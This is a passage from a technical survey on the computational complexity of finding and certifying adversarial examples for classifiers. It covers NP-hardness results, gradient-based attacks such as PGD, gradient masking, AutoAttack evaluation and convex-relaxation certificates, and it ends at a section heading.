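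The problem becomes NP-complete when each function is a ReLU network and the inputs are continuous or finely divided. This may seem odd, since each network has only one input. But depth can make a function of one variable very complicated. The function

2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times in a row takes 20 ReLUs and gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces, so even finding the lowest point of one component can take exponentially long. A component with one hidden layer of n ReLUs has at most n + 1 pieces and causes no such problem.

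Bassan and colleagues also considered what share of the possible values of some features would leave the prediction unchanged. Computing this share exactly is #P-complete, as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, even when each feature has only a few values. For these models, finding the worst change is therefore easier than computing exactly how often a random change would succeed. Random sampling still gives a good estimate.

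### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. If it measures closeness in ℓ2, the exact distance to a change of label takes polynomial time to compute. The points closer to a training example z than to another example z′ lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two. The points whose nearest example is z therefore satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one for each other example. For every example with a different label from the input's, the attacker solves a convex program to find the point nearest the input that satisfies that example's inequalities, then keeps the closest of these points. With an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ budget, the convex programs are linear programs.

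For a nearest-neighbor classifier, half the distance from x to the nearest example with a different label can underestimate how far x must move to change its label. Suppose x = (0, 0) is a training example with label A, and the only example with label B is at (4, 0). Half the distance between them is 2. But if (2, 1) is another example with label A, it is closer to the midpoint (2, 0) than (4, 0) is, so moving x to the midpoint or slightly past it doesn't change the label. A point is at least as close to (4, 0) as to (2, 1) when 4x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 11, and the nearest such point to x is (2.2, −1.1), at a distance of about 2.46.

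When the k nearest examples vote, one can run the same computation for every possible set of k neighbours. This takes polynomial time for any fixed k but quickly becomes impractical. With 10,000 examples and k = 5, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ sets, though this count doesn't rule out a faster method.

### Quantised networks and discrete inputs

Quantisation stores the numbers in a network with few bits, which makes the network smaller and faster but does not make exact assessment easy. Sälzer and Lange's construction showed that reachability is NP-hard even with only three weight values. Quantising the arithmetic can even raise the complexity. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer proved PSPACE-completeness for networks that run in fixed- or floating-point arithmetic, with specifications about bit vectors. PSPACE,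 the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. The plain attack question stays in NP under the conditions given earlier.

Some inputs, such as the yes/no features that record which functions a program calls, change only in whole steps. If every input is 0 or 1, the 3-SAT proof for ReLU networks becomes simpler, because the network no longer has to exclude values in between. For a linear classifier, discrete steps add little difficulty under an ℓ0 budget, since the attacker can still sort the features by how much each change would lower the score.

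Rules about which inputs are valid can make even a linear classifier hard to attack optimally. A malware author, for instance, must keep the program working. Suppose the classifier reads only one yes/no feature, z. A file without z is always valid, but a file with z is valid only if its other features satisfy a Boolean formula. If the attacker starts without z and may change every feature, a valid attack exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. An exact assessment that ignores such rules may report attacks that nobody could carry out.

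| Classifier | Budget | Complexity of the exact question | Reason or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Polynomial | Dual-norm formula |
| Single decision tree | All the usual norms | Polynomial | Check each leaf |
| Tree ensemble | All the usual norms | NP-complete | *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* |
| Stump ensemble | ℓ0, ℓ∞ | Polynomial | Treat each feature separately |
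| Stump ensemble | ℓ1, ℓ2 | NP-complete, but fast for coarse numbers | Subset sum |
| Additive model with cubic splines | ℓ0 | Polynomial | Bassan and colleagues |
| Additive model with ReLU networks | ℓ0 | Polynomial with a fixed number of values per feature, otherwise NP-complete | Bassan and colleagues |
| Single nearest neighbour in ℓ2 | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Polynomial | One convex program per training example |
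| ReLU network | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | NP-complete | Marro and Lombardi |
| ReLU network with three weight values | Linear constraints | NP-complete (reachability) | Sälzer and Lange |
| Network in finite-width arithmetic | Bit-vector specifications | PSPACE-complete | Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, as Wurm reports |

### Networks with few inputs

The 3-SAT reductions use one network input for each variable, so they need networks with many inputs and leave open whether the problem is easy for networks with few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) settled much of this question.

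One simple exact method lists every region in which the network is linear. Suppose the network has d inputs and ℓ layers, counting the output layer, with at most n ReLUs in each hidden layer. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary, and n such boundaries create at most about nᵈ regions. The next hidden layer can cut each of these into about nᵈ smaller ones, and so on. A linear program then finds the best attack in each final region. The method takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network.

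For n = 100 and ℓ = 2, the bound is 10⁶ steps with three inputs and 10⁶⁰ with thirty. The exact maximum number of regions is smaller, at 166,751 for three inputs and about 5 × 10²⁵ for thirty. A computer that checked a billion regions per second would finish the three-input case almost immediately, but the thirty-input case could take about 1.6 billion years. The 100 ReLUs have about 10³⁰ possible patterns of active and inactive units, so with few inputs most patterns never occur.

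Here d counts only the inputs the attacker can change. If an attacker can alter only three known pixels of an MNIST image, the other 781 are constants and d is 3. If the attacker can choose which three pixels to alter, there are about 80 million such problems to solve, each small for a network with one hidden layer.

The running time of this method has d in the exponent of n. An algorithm that took 2ᵈ × n steps would also slow down as d grew, but for d = 30 and n = 100 it would need only about 10¹¹ steps. Parameterised complexity is the study of which problems have algorithms like the second one. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a polynomial in the input size, where f can be any function but the polynomial's exponent does not depend on d.

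Researchers use a series of classes called W[1], W[2] and so on to identify problems that probably have no such algorithm. The classes are defined using the task of finding an input with exactly k ones that satisfies a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates, where k is the parameter. A problem is in W[t] if it reduces to this task for circuits of bounded depth in which no path from input to output passes through more than t gates with three or more inputs. A problem is W[t]-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in W[t]. Each class contains the one before it, and most researchers expect it to contain harder problems as well.

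Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether an ℓ-layer ReLU network has a positive output anywhere is W[ℓ−1]-hard when parameterized by d. A fixed-parameter algorithm is therefore unlikely even with one hidden layer, and each extra layer makes the problem hard for the next class in the W hierarchy.

The proof for one hidden layer starts from the problem of finding one node of each colour in a graph with k colours, such that every two chosen nodes are joined by an edge. Each node gets a whole number such that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. For example, the graph could have red nodes 1 and 2, green nodes 4 and 8, and blue nodes 13 and 21, with edges 1–8, 1–13, 8–13 and 2–4. The network has one input per colour, whose value is the number of the chosen node. It adds a spike of height 1 whenever an input equals the number of a node of its colour, and another whenever two inputs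 add up to the sum of the two node numbers on an edge between their colours.

The input (1, 8, 13) gets three spikes for its nodes and three for the sums 9, 14 and 21, a total of 6. The input (2, 8, 13) gets three node spikes and one edge spike, a total of 4. Without the edge 8–13, no input could score above 5. The spikes are narrow enough that inputs between whole numbers cannot do better. Each spike takes three ReLUs, so a large graph needs a large network, but the number of inputs stays at k. So a fast method for networks with few inputs would quickly find small groups of this kind in huge graphs, which researchers believe is impossible. The same hardness holds when the inputs must lie in a large enough box. A box with equal sides is an ℓ∞ ball, so the result covers attacks within a budget.

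A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, gives a more precise limit. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with k variables in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than k. Reducing the time from 1.3ᵏ to 1.2ᵏ would not contradict it. Under this hypothesis, Froese and colleagues show that for a fixed number of layers the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d, so a better method than enumeration could reduce the exponent only by a constant factor. Such a method might halve an exponent of 30, for example, but that would still leave 100¹⁵, or 10³⁰.

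### Narrow networks and uncertain weights

Depth causes a similar problem. Froese and colleagues show that the positivity question is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks of arbitrary depth with four inputs and at most four units in each hidden layer, when the allowed inputs form a convex region such as an ℓ∞ ball. With n = d = 4, the enumeration bound is 256^(ℓ − 1), which passes 10²⁴ at eleven layers.

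The construction stores a whole string of bits in one input, as base-4 digits that are all 1 or 3. Most numbers also contain other digits, so they don't represent any string. The value 0.5 caused the same problem in the Reluplex proof. The network handles it by using one of its four coordinates to record whether it has read an invalid digit. If the same small network runs repeatedly, as in a control loop, with no limit on the number of runs, then whether it ever reaches a given set of states is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always answers the question correctly.

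All these results assume that the analyst knows the weights exactly, but memory faults, analog hardware or an attacker who flips stored bits can change the weights. Wurm lets each weight lie anywhere in a small interval around its nominal value, and shows that deciding whether some choice of weights and input violates a specification is ∃ℝ-complete. ∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and is probably larger.

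This holds even for networks without ReLUs, where every unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Such a network is linear and easy to check when the weights are known, but if they are unknown, a two-layer path multiplies the input by w₁w₂, so the constraints involve products of unknowns and linear programming no longer applies.

Random variation in the weights does not remove the difficulty either. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian on networks whose weights and biases are all perturbed by clipped and rounded Gaussian noise. No sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on such networks unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve quickly with a small chance of error. This weakens a common objection that the hardness proofs depend on precisely tuned weights. But the noise is added to constructed networks, so the result does not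 show that trained networks are hard to verify.

### Approximating the smallest perturbation

A problem can be NP-hard to solve exactly and still have a good approximate solution. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. A simple polynomial-time method always finds a split with at least half the maximum number of edges between the groups.

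This guarantee also holds for some networks. For example, a network with one hidden layer can take one input per node of a graph and compute the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges as its score. If the inputs start at 0 and the ℓ∞ budget is 1, the maximum score is twice the largest cut, because the score reaches its maximum at a point where every input is 1 or −1. Setting each input to 1 or −1 by a coin toss gives at least half the maximum on average. For a triangle, the maximum is 4 and the average is 3.

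ReLU networks in general have no such guarantee. A certificate gives a lower bound r on r₀, the size of the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that changes the output, and its approximation ratio is r₀/r. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.2. In the theorem, n is described as the number of neurons, but in the proof it is the number of elements in a covering problem, and the network also needs other units. It is therefore safer to read the excluded factor as logarithmic in the size of the network.

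The covering problem is set cover, where the goal is to find the fewest sets from a given list that together contain every element. The network has one input per set, and all inputs start at 0. Raising an input to 1 selects its set and adds 1 to the attack's ℓ1 norm. The output changes only when the selected sets cover every element, so the size of the smallest attack is essentially the number of sets needed. Earlier work showed that approximating this number to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n is NP-hard.

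Fractional inputs again need special treatment. With the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, a cover needs two sets. But if the network added up the inputs for each element, setting every input to ½ would give each element a total of 1, while the inputs themselves would sum to only 1.5 instead of 2. Weng and colleagues prevent this by having each element take the largest of its inputs instead of their sum, and by counting an input as selected only if it exceeds 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of sets. The attacker can then reduce the sum of the inputs by at most a fraction 1/d, which is a third here but negligible when there are many sets.

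The theorem applies to both lower and upper bounds on the smallest perturbation. Multiplying a lower bound by its guaranteed ratio gives an upper bound with the same ratio, so an attack that always found a perturbation within the excluded factor of the smallest one would also contradict the theorem.

Much larger approximation factors are also impossible, in any of the usual norms. In Wurm's 3-SAT network, described earlier, the total starts at 0 and can reach n, the number of clauses, only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. Otherwise it never exceeds n − 1. We can add an input x₀, which starts at 0, and add max(0, x₀ − 1,000,000) to the total. The classifier changes its answer when the new total reaches n − ½.

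An ℓ∞ perturbation of ½ is enough for an attack if the formula is satisfiable, but otherwise an attack must move x₀ by more than a million. Any polynomial-time method that always estimated the distance to within a factor of a million would therefore solve 3-SAT. Replacing a million with a number that has a hundred more digits barely enlarges the network. A network whose alternative attack is so far away is artificial, whereas all relevant inputs in Weng and colleagues' construction lie between 0 and 1.

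### Approximating the output and the Lipschitz constant

An analyst could instead fix the budget and estimate how far the score can move. Froese and colleagues show that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network over a region with flat faces is NP-hard within any multiplicative factor. Their proof converts an NP-hard problem into a network whose maximum output is positive if the problem has a solution and at most 0 otherwise. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand has the right sign, which is enough to tell whether the problem has a solution.

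This argument does not cover estimates with a fixed additive error, such as 0.1, but those can also be hard to compute. In the graph construction above, the maximum is 6 if the group of nodes exists and at most 5 if it does not, so an estimate with an error below ½ is enough to tell whether the group exists. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises that threshold to 500. For smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves hardness with an explicit tolerance δ. Even for networks of width 6, it is NP-complete to tell whether some output comes within δ of a target region or every output stays more than 2δ away.

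Many certificates use the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If a score is 5 away from the threshold and has Lipschitz constant 10, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can make it reach the threshold. For a ReLU network, the constant equals the largest dual norm of the gradient in any linear region, so computing it exactly also means searching the regions.

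Froese and colleagues prove that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, in every ℓp norm including ℓ∞. They adapt the graph network by adding an input that shifts all the others together, so that the slopes of all the spikes add up. In the example with three colours, the constant is at least 288 if the group exists and at most 280 if it does not. These bounds differ by less than 3%, and the relative gap shrinks as the number of colours grows, so this proof does not rule out a good approximation. They also describe a randomised approximation algorithm for these networks that is fixed-parameter tractable in d.

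For ReLU networks with two hidden layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Passing a network's output f through one more ReLU gives max(0, f). If f is never positive, this function is 0 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, for the networks used in the proof, the constant is positive. Any approximation with a guaranteed factor must distinguish these two cases.

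Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time estimator is accurate to within the excluded factors on every network. Under the same assumption, any polynomial-time attack and polynomial-time certificate must give distances more than a factor of ten apart on some networks. Otherwise, either one would approximate the true distance to within that factor on every network. On a particular network and input, the analyst can compute both distances and measure the gap.

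## Searching for an attack with gradients

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the vector of rates at which a quantity changes with each input coordinate. A function that only indicates whether the output is wrong has no useful gradient, because its value jumps at the decision boundary and is constant everywhere else. The attacker therefore replaces it with a loss, a differentiable function that tends to rise as the output gets closer to being wrong, and looks for a point within the budget where the loss is high.

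### Choosing the loss

The margin loss is the highest rival score minus the correct class's score. It is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the output is wrong. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is the exponential of that class's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Networks are usually trained on cross-entropy, so the code for its gradient already exists.

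With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which rises whenever the margin falls, so both losses are highest at the same inputs. With more classes they can disagree. Suppose the correct class is "cat" and two perturbed inputs have these scores:

| Input | Cat | Dog | Fox | Output | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Cat | −0.1 | 1.03 |
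| B | 1 | 1.1 | −3 | Dog | 0.1 | 0.75 |

Cross-entropy is higher at A, but only B is an attack.

Cross-entropy also fails when margins are very large. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), the gradient of this loss is −w divided by 1 + e^margin. Multiplying the weights by 30 raises the margin at x from 5 to 150 without changing any decision, but makes the gradient about 3 × 10⁶¹ times shorter. In 32-bit arithmetic the gradient rounds to zero, so the search never moves and the classifier looks robust. The gradient of the margin loss is −w regardless of the margin, so it remains usable.

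### The projected gradient update

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats two operations. It moves the perturbation δ a short way in the direction that raises the loss, and if the result is over budget, it returns δ to the nearest point of the ball. (The name comes from minimisation, although an attack climbs.) With g for the gradient of the loss at the current point and α for the step size, the updates are:

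- ℓ∞: add α·sign(g) to δ, then clip every coordinate to the range from −ε to ε.
- ℓ2: add α·g/‖g‖₂ to δ, then multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its length exceeds ε.

For images, the search also clips each pixel to its valid range.

The ℓ∞ update uses only the signs of the gradient because each coordinate can move by the full amount regardless of the others. If the loss were linear, this would be the best possible step of its size. On a linear classifier, a single step with α = ε therefore gives the exact answer. For w = (3, 4), x = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.8, the ℓ∞ step is (−0.8, −0.8), which lowers the score from 5 to −0.6. The ℓ2 step is (−0.48, −0.64), which lowers it to 1. Both scores match the exact values in the earlier table. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the single-step ℓ∞ version, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

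On a nonlinear network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the attacker takes many smaller steps. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of ε/4 from a random point in the ball, with three restarts, and counted an image as robust only if every restart failed. These steps add up to 5ε, enough to cross the ball more than twice, whereas ten steps of ε/100 would cover only a tenth of its radius. Steps can also be too large. An ℓ∞ step of 2ε sends every coordinate with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its range, so the search visits almost only corners.

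A successful search proves that an attack exists, but the analyst should check that the attack still works after rounding the pixels to values an image file can store. If the perturbed image barely crosses the boundary, rounding may move it back.

But a failed search may only mean that the search was too weak. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that one CIFAR-10 network, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, had an accuracy of 62.3% under FGSM, 53.9% under 20 steps of PGD and 49.1% under a stronger set of attacks. At least 13% of the test images therefore withstood FGSM's single step but fell to the stronger set, and nobody knows how many of the remaining 49.1% would fall to a better search.

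A loss that has stopped rising doesn't show that no attack exists, because the loss also flattens when the search is stuck. In Durgule's experiments, the loss levelled off within the attack's 20 steps, but the average loss curves looked much alike for networks with substantially different accuracy under attack. The number of steps before the first error separated the networks better. The study covers one small architecture on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

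### A local maximum in the satisfiability network

The one-hidden-layer network built earlier to evaluate 3-SAT formulas shows how a search can get stuck even when every gradient is correct. Take the formula

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3).

The original input is the centre (½, ½, ½), the ℓ∞ budget is ½, and an attack must raise the score to at least −½. The computed gradient is zero at the centre, because software usually assigns max(0, z) a slope of 0 at z = 0 and neither clause is short of a true literal. A gradient search that starts there never moves, so the attacker needs a random start.

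The point (0, 0, 0) satisfies the second clause but not the first, so it scores −1. At a nearby point (a, b, c), where none of the coordinates can be negative, the first clause adds a + b + c, while the terms that push inputs towards 0 or 1 subtract 2(a + b + c). The score is therefore −1 − (a + b + c). Every small move the budget allows lowers the score, so (0, 0, 0) is a strict local maximum and the search stops there.

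Yet (1, 0, 0) satisfies both clauses and scores 0. On the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), the score falls from −1 to −1.5 at the halfway point and returns to −1 only two thirds of the way along.

For this formula, the gradient always pushes each coordinate away from ½, so the search ends at the corner nearest its starting point. Two of the eight corners, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), violate a clause, so a random start fails a quarter of the time, and three restarts all fail about once in 64 attempts.

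Restarts do not help much on harder formulas. If the terms that push inputs towards 0 or 1 are multiplied by the number of clauses, the reduction stays valid and this push becomes stronger than the combined pull of all the clauses. Each restart then amounts to guessing an assignment at random. For a formula with 50 variables and one satisfying assignment, the search would need about 10¹⁵ restarts on average.

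### Why the search usually works anyway

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. Gradient search fails on the satisfiability network because the gradient reverses when a coordinate crosses ½. If a network's gradient stays nearly constant over the distance an attack needs to cover, the network is nearly linear there, and one gradient step is enough.

Suppose a step along the gradient would change the score by η if the network were linear, and the gradient changes by at most a fraction r of its initial length during the step. The actual change in the score then differs from η by at most r|η|. For example, if the score is 1, the gradient has length 1 and r = 0.2, a step of length 1.5 against the gradient flips the sign of the score, leaving it between −0.8 and −0.2.

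Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that random networks usually meet this condition. Their network has k hidden units and computes

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_i ψ(w_i·x),

where ψ is the activation function, each aᵢ is 1 or −1 at random, and each wᵢ is a random Gaussian vector of length about 1. The input has d coordinates and length √d. With high probability, the score and the length of the gradient are both of constant size, and the gradient barely changes within distances much smaller than √d. A step of constant length therefore changes the output. Relative to the input, that is a perturbation of order 1/√d, or about 2% for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values, up to a constant factor.

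For smooth activation functions, the theorem requires the number of hidden units, k, to be less than exponential in d. For ReLU, it also requires k to be at least about d·log²d. With ReLU, a step along the single direction Σ aᵢwᵢ works for any input with high probability, and only the sign of the step depends on the output.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided that the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. The proof's conditions are far from practical. With one hidden layer as wide as the input and the proof's unspecified constant set to 1, the width would have to be around 10⁷⁸⁰. The theorem is therefore best read as explaining why the attack works in very wide networks. Bartlett and colleagues also show that if the number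 of layers grows polynomially with d, a random network computes an almost constant function and so cannot be attacked.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for a wider range of activation functions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that one step succeeds with probability at least 0.95 on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. The proof requires a fixed depth, restricted layer widths and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

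*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) objects that nobody deploys random networks, and studies trained two-layer ReLU networks instead. It proves that in some settings, training by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) leads to networks that small ℓ2 perturbations can fool, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist. *Feature Averaging* (2024) gives an explicit perturbation of this kind, built from the centres of the clusters in the training data. These theorems cover particular data and small architectures. They make it less surprising that attacks on ordinary trained networks succeed so often, but do not guarantee that a search will find an attack on a given network.

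Training can also remove the near-linearity that makes one step sufficient. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained on single-step attacks resist them somewhat but remain vulnerable to searches with several steps. Measuring how often a longer search misses an existing attack requires comparing its results with exact distances.

### Words, codes and other discrete inputs

A text has one word at each position, and a medical record either contains a diagnosis code or does not, so an attacker cannot add a fraction of a word or code. These inputs are usually encoded as one-hot vectors. Each position gets a vector with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. Classifiers typically turn each option into an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training.

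The relaxation allows the one-hot vector to be any list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, like probabilities. The classifier then receives a weighted average of embeddings, and the attacker can adjust the weights by gradient steps. At the end, the attacker rounds each position to its most probable option.

An attack that works on the relaxed input can fail after rounding. Suppose the embedding of a word is a single number, the two permitted replacements have embeddings −1 and 1, and the classifier makes an error only between −½ and ½. Giving each replacement a probability of ½ produces the average 0, which fools the classifier, but neither replacement has that embedding. Rounding gives −1 or 1, and the classifier handles both correctly. The attacker therefore has to run the classifier on the rounded input to know whether the attack works.

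There is no such gap if the score is linear in the probabilities, because a linear function over these choices always has a maximum at a one-hot vector. This still holds when the budget limits the attack to a whole number of replacements. For other scores, the maximum of the relaxed problem is an upper bound on the damage, since the relaxed problem includes every real choice. But gradient search may stop below that maximum, so its result is not a guaranteed bound.

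Some attacks on text move the embedding freely and then look for the word with the nearest embedding. According to *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang et al., 2020), these methods are not guaranteed to succeed. Synonyms may lie far apart in the embedding space, and replacing even one word can move the input beyond the region where the gradient is accurate.

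Greedy search avoids rounding altogether. It tries every permitted edit, keeps the one that raises the wrong class's score most, and repeats until it has used up its K edits. How well this works depends on how the edits interact. Let g(S) be the highest score the attacker can reach using some or all of the edits in a set S, with g = 0 for no edits. The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value, over all sets S and A of the sizes considered, of

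(sum of the gains from adding each edit in A to S separately) / (gain from adding all of A to S at once).

If γ is at least 1, g is submodular, meaning that edits have diminishing returns. If γ is between 0 and 1, g is weakly submodular, meaning that edits may reinforce one another, but only to a limited extent. Greedy search then reaches at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value possible with K edits, which is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and about 10% for γ = 0.1.

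The guarantee applies to the score, so it does not always ensure that the classifier changes its answer. Suppose the best attack would give the wrong class a probability of 0.9, and the classifier changes its answer at 0.5. With γ = 1, greedy search reaches at least 0.57 and succeeds, but with γ = 0.5 it may reach only 0.35. The guarantee can also rule out an attack. If γ is known to be 1 and greedy search reaches only 0.2, no attack with the same number of edits can exceed 0.2/0.63, or about 0.32, so none can change the classifier's answer.

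Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on γ from the smoothness of the classifier: the score must stay within fixed quadratic limits of its linear approximation. For scores that are not concave, the bound gets worse as the gradient shrinks. However, smoothness is not enough when edits are all-or-nothing. Consider three yes/no edits and the score

b₁ + b₂ − 3(b₁ − b₂)² + 0.1b₃,

where bᵢ is 1 if the attacker makes edit i and 0 otherwise. This function is smooth and concave, and its gradient at the start is not zero. Making edit 1 or edit 2 alone lowers the score to −2, while making both raises it to 2, so γ is 0. With two edits allowed, greedy search takes edit 3 first and finishes at 0.1. The theorem as stated would give this score a positive γ, so an analyst should not infer the guarantee from smoothness alone.

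Greedy search did much better in experiments than this example might suggest. Wang and colleagues attacked a recurrent network that predicted heart disease from the records of 7,314 patients. A full greedy search, with up to an hour per attack, succeeded every time and needed one change on average. A faster version used the gradient to pick two candidate edits at each step and tested only those. Within 60 seconds it succeeded on 98% of records, compared with 10% for a search that picked its candidates at random, and it needed about two changes on average. The gradient was a useful guide to which edits to test, even though no edit was small.

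The same study restricted some networks to positive weights, which makes g submodular. These networks were easier to attack, and on a second dataset of computer intrusions the restriction also reduced ordinary accuracy from 96% to 89%.

### When the gradient is misleading

Gradient search can fail even when a classifier is not robust. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a defender rounds each input coordinate to the nearest 0.1 before applying the linear classifier with w = (3, 4). The score is now constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists, and PGD never leaves its starting point. But rounding does not change the attack at (0.2, −0.3), which still scores −0.6. Tree ensembles, which are common for tabular data, also have piecewise constant scores, so their gradients are zero even when no one intended a defence.

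In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Several of the defences had 0% accuracy once the attack used better gradients. Adversarial training with PGD, which trains a network on attacked inputs, did not rely on masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

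Athalye and colleagues matched each cause of masking with a remedy. If an operation such as rounding has no useful derivative, the attacker runs it normally to compute the output but replaces it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. In the example above, treating rounding as if it left the input unchanged restores the gradient, and the attacker finds the attack in one step. If the classifier uses random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the noise, a method called expectation over transformation. If a long chain of computations makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can sometimes rewrite the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient no longer passes through the chain.

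They also listed five symptoms that an analyst can check:

| Test | Symptom of masking | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one-step and many-step attacks | One step succeeds more often | A many-step search that works should do at least as well |
| Run an attack that ignores the gradient | It beats the gradient attack | The gradient attack has more information |
| Remove the limit on the budget | Some inputs still resist | An attacker without a limit can always succeed |
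| Sample 100,000 or more random perturbations | They include attacks that the gradient search missed | A search should beat random guessing |
| Increase ε gradually | The success rate does not rise | A larger ball contains every smaller attack |

If pixels lie between 0 and 1, the third test can use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 instead of an unlimited one. That budget lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a classifier can give that image only one label. With ten equally common classes, accuracy above 10% at this budget means the attack is failing.

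It also helps to count the inputs whose gradient is exactly zero and to check whether accuracy keeps falling with more steps or restarts. If it does, the search has not converged and the reported accuracy is too high.

A classifier that shows none of the five symptoms may still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network and passes all five checks. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one version raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. When the attacker averaged 25 noisy gradients per step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the undefended network. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding this averaged attack to the checks, but warn that some masking may still go unnoticed.

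### Standard attack suites and leaderboards

Since researchers who test their own defences may choose weak attacks or poor settings, the field has largely adopted AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks by Croce and Hein. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that divides the margin by a difference between scores, which prevents the scaling problem described earlier. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the output, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random changes and no gradients.

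According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack also catches failures that a single-step test would miss. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), CIFAR-10 networks trained on single-step attacks from a random start had 43% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 but 0% at 12/255. Networks trained with another single-step method kept 30% at 12/255.

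AutoAttack is still the standard tool in 2026 (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026), and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank image classifiers. The defended models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have accuracies under AutoAttack of 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 26% to 64% on ImageNet at 4/255. These figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy.

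Defenders can also design against a fixed suite, and a defence can resist all four attacks without being robust. The paper that introduced the leaderboard, *RobustBench*, therefore restricts which kinds of model may enter and invites adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Problems still emerge after publication. *Auto-ART* describes later work that found masked gradients in TRADES, a well-established training method, under some training settings. It also describes flawed tests of defences that clean an image with a generative model before classifying it. Those tests overstated robustness because they used incorrect gradients and only one random cleaning per image.

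## Bounding the damage with convex relaxations

Unlike a gradient search, a certificate has to cover every point within the budget. A convex relaxation does this by enlarging the set of outputs the network can produce within the budget until the set has a simple shape. The larger set still contains the output of every real attack, so if the lowest score in it is positive, no attack exists. If the lowest score is negative, an attack may or may not exist, because the network may be unable to produce the output with that score.

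### Interval bounds

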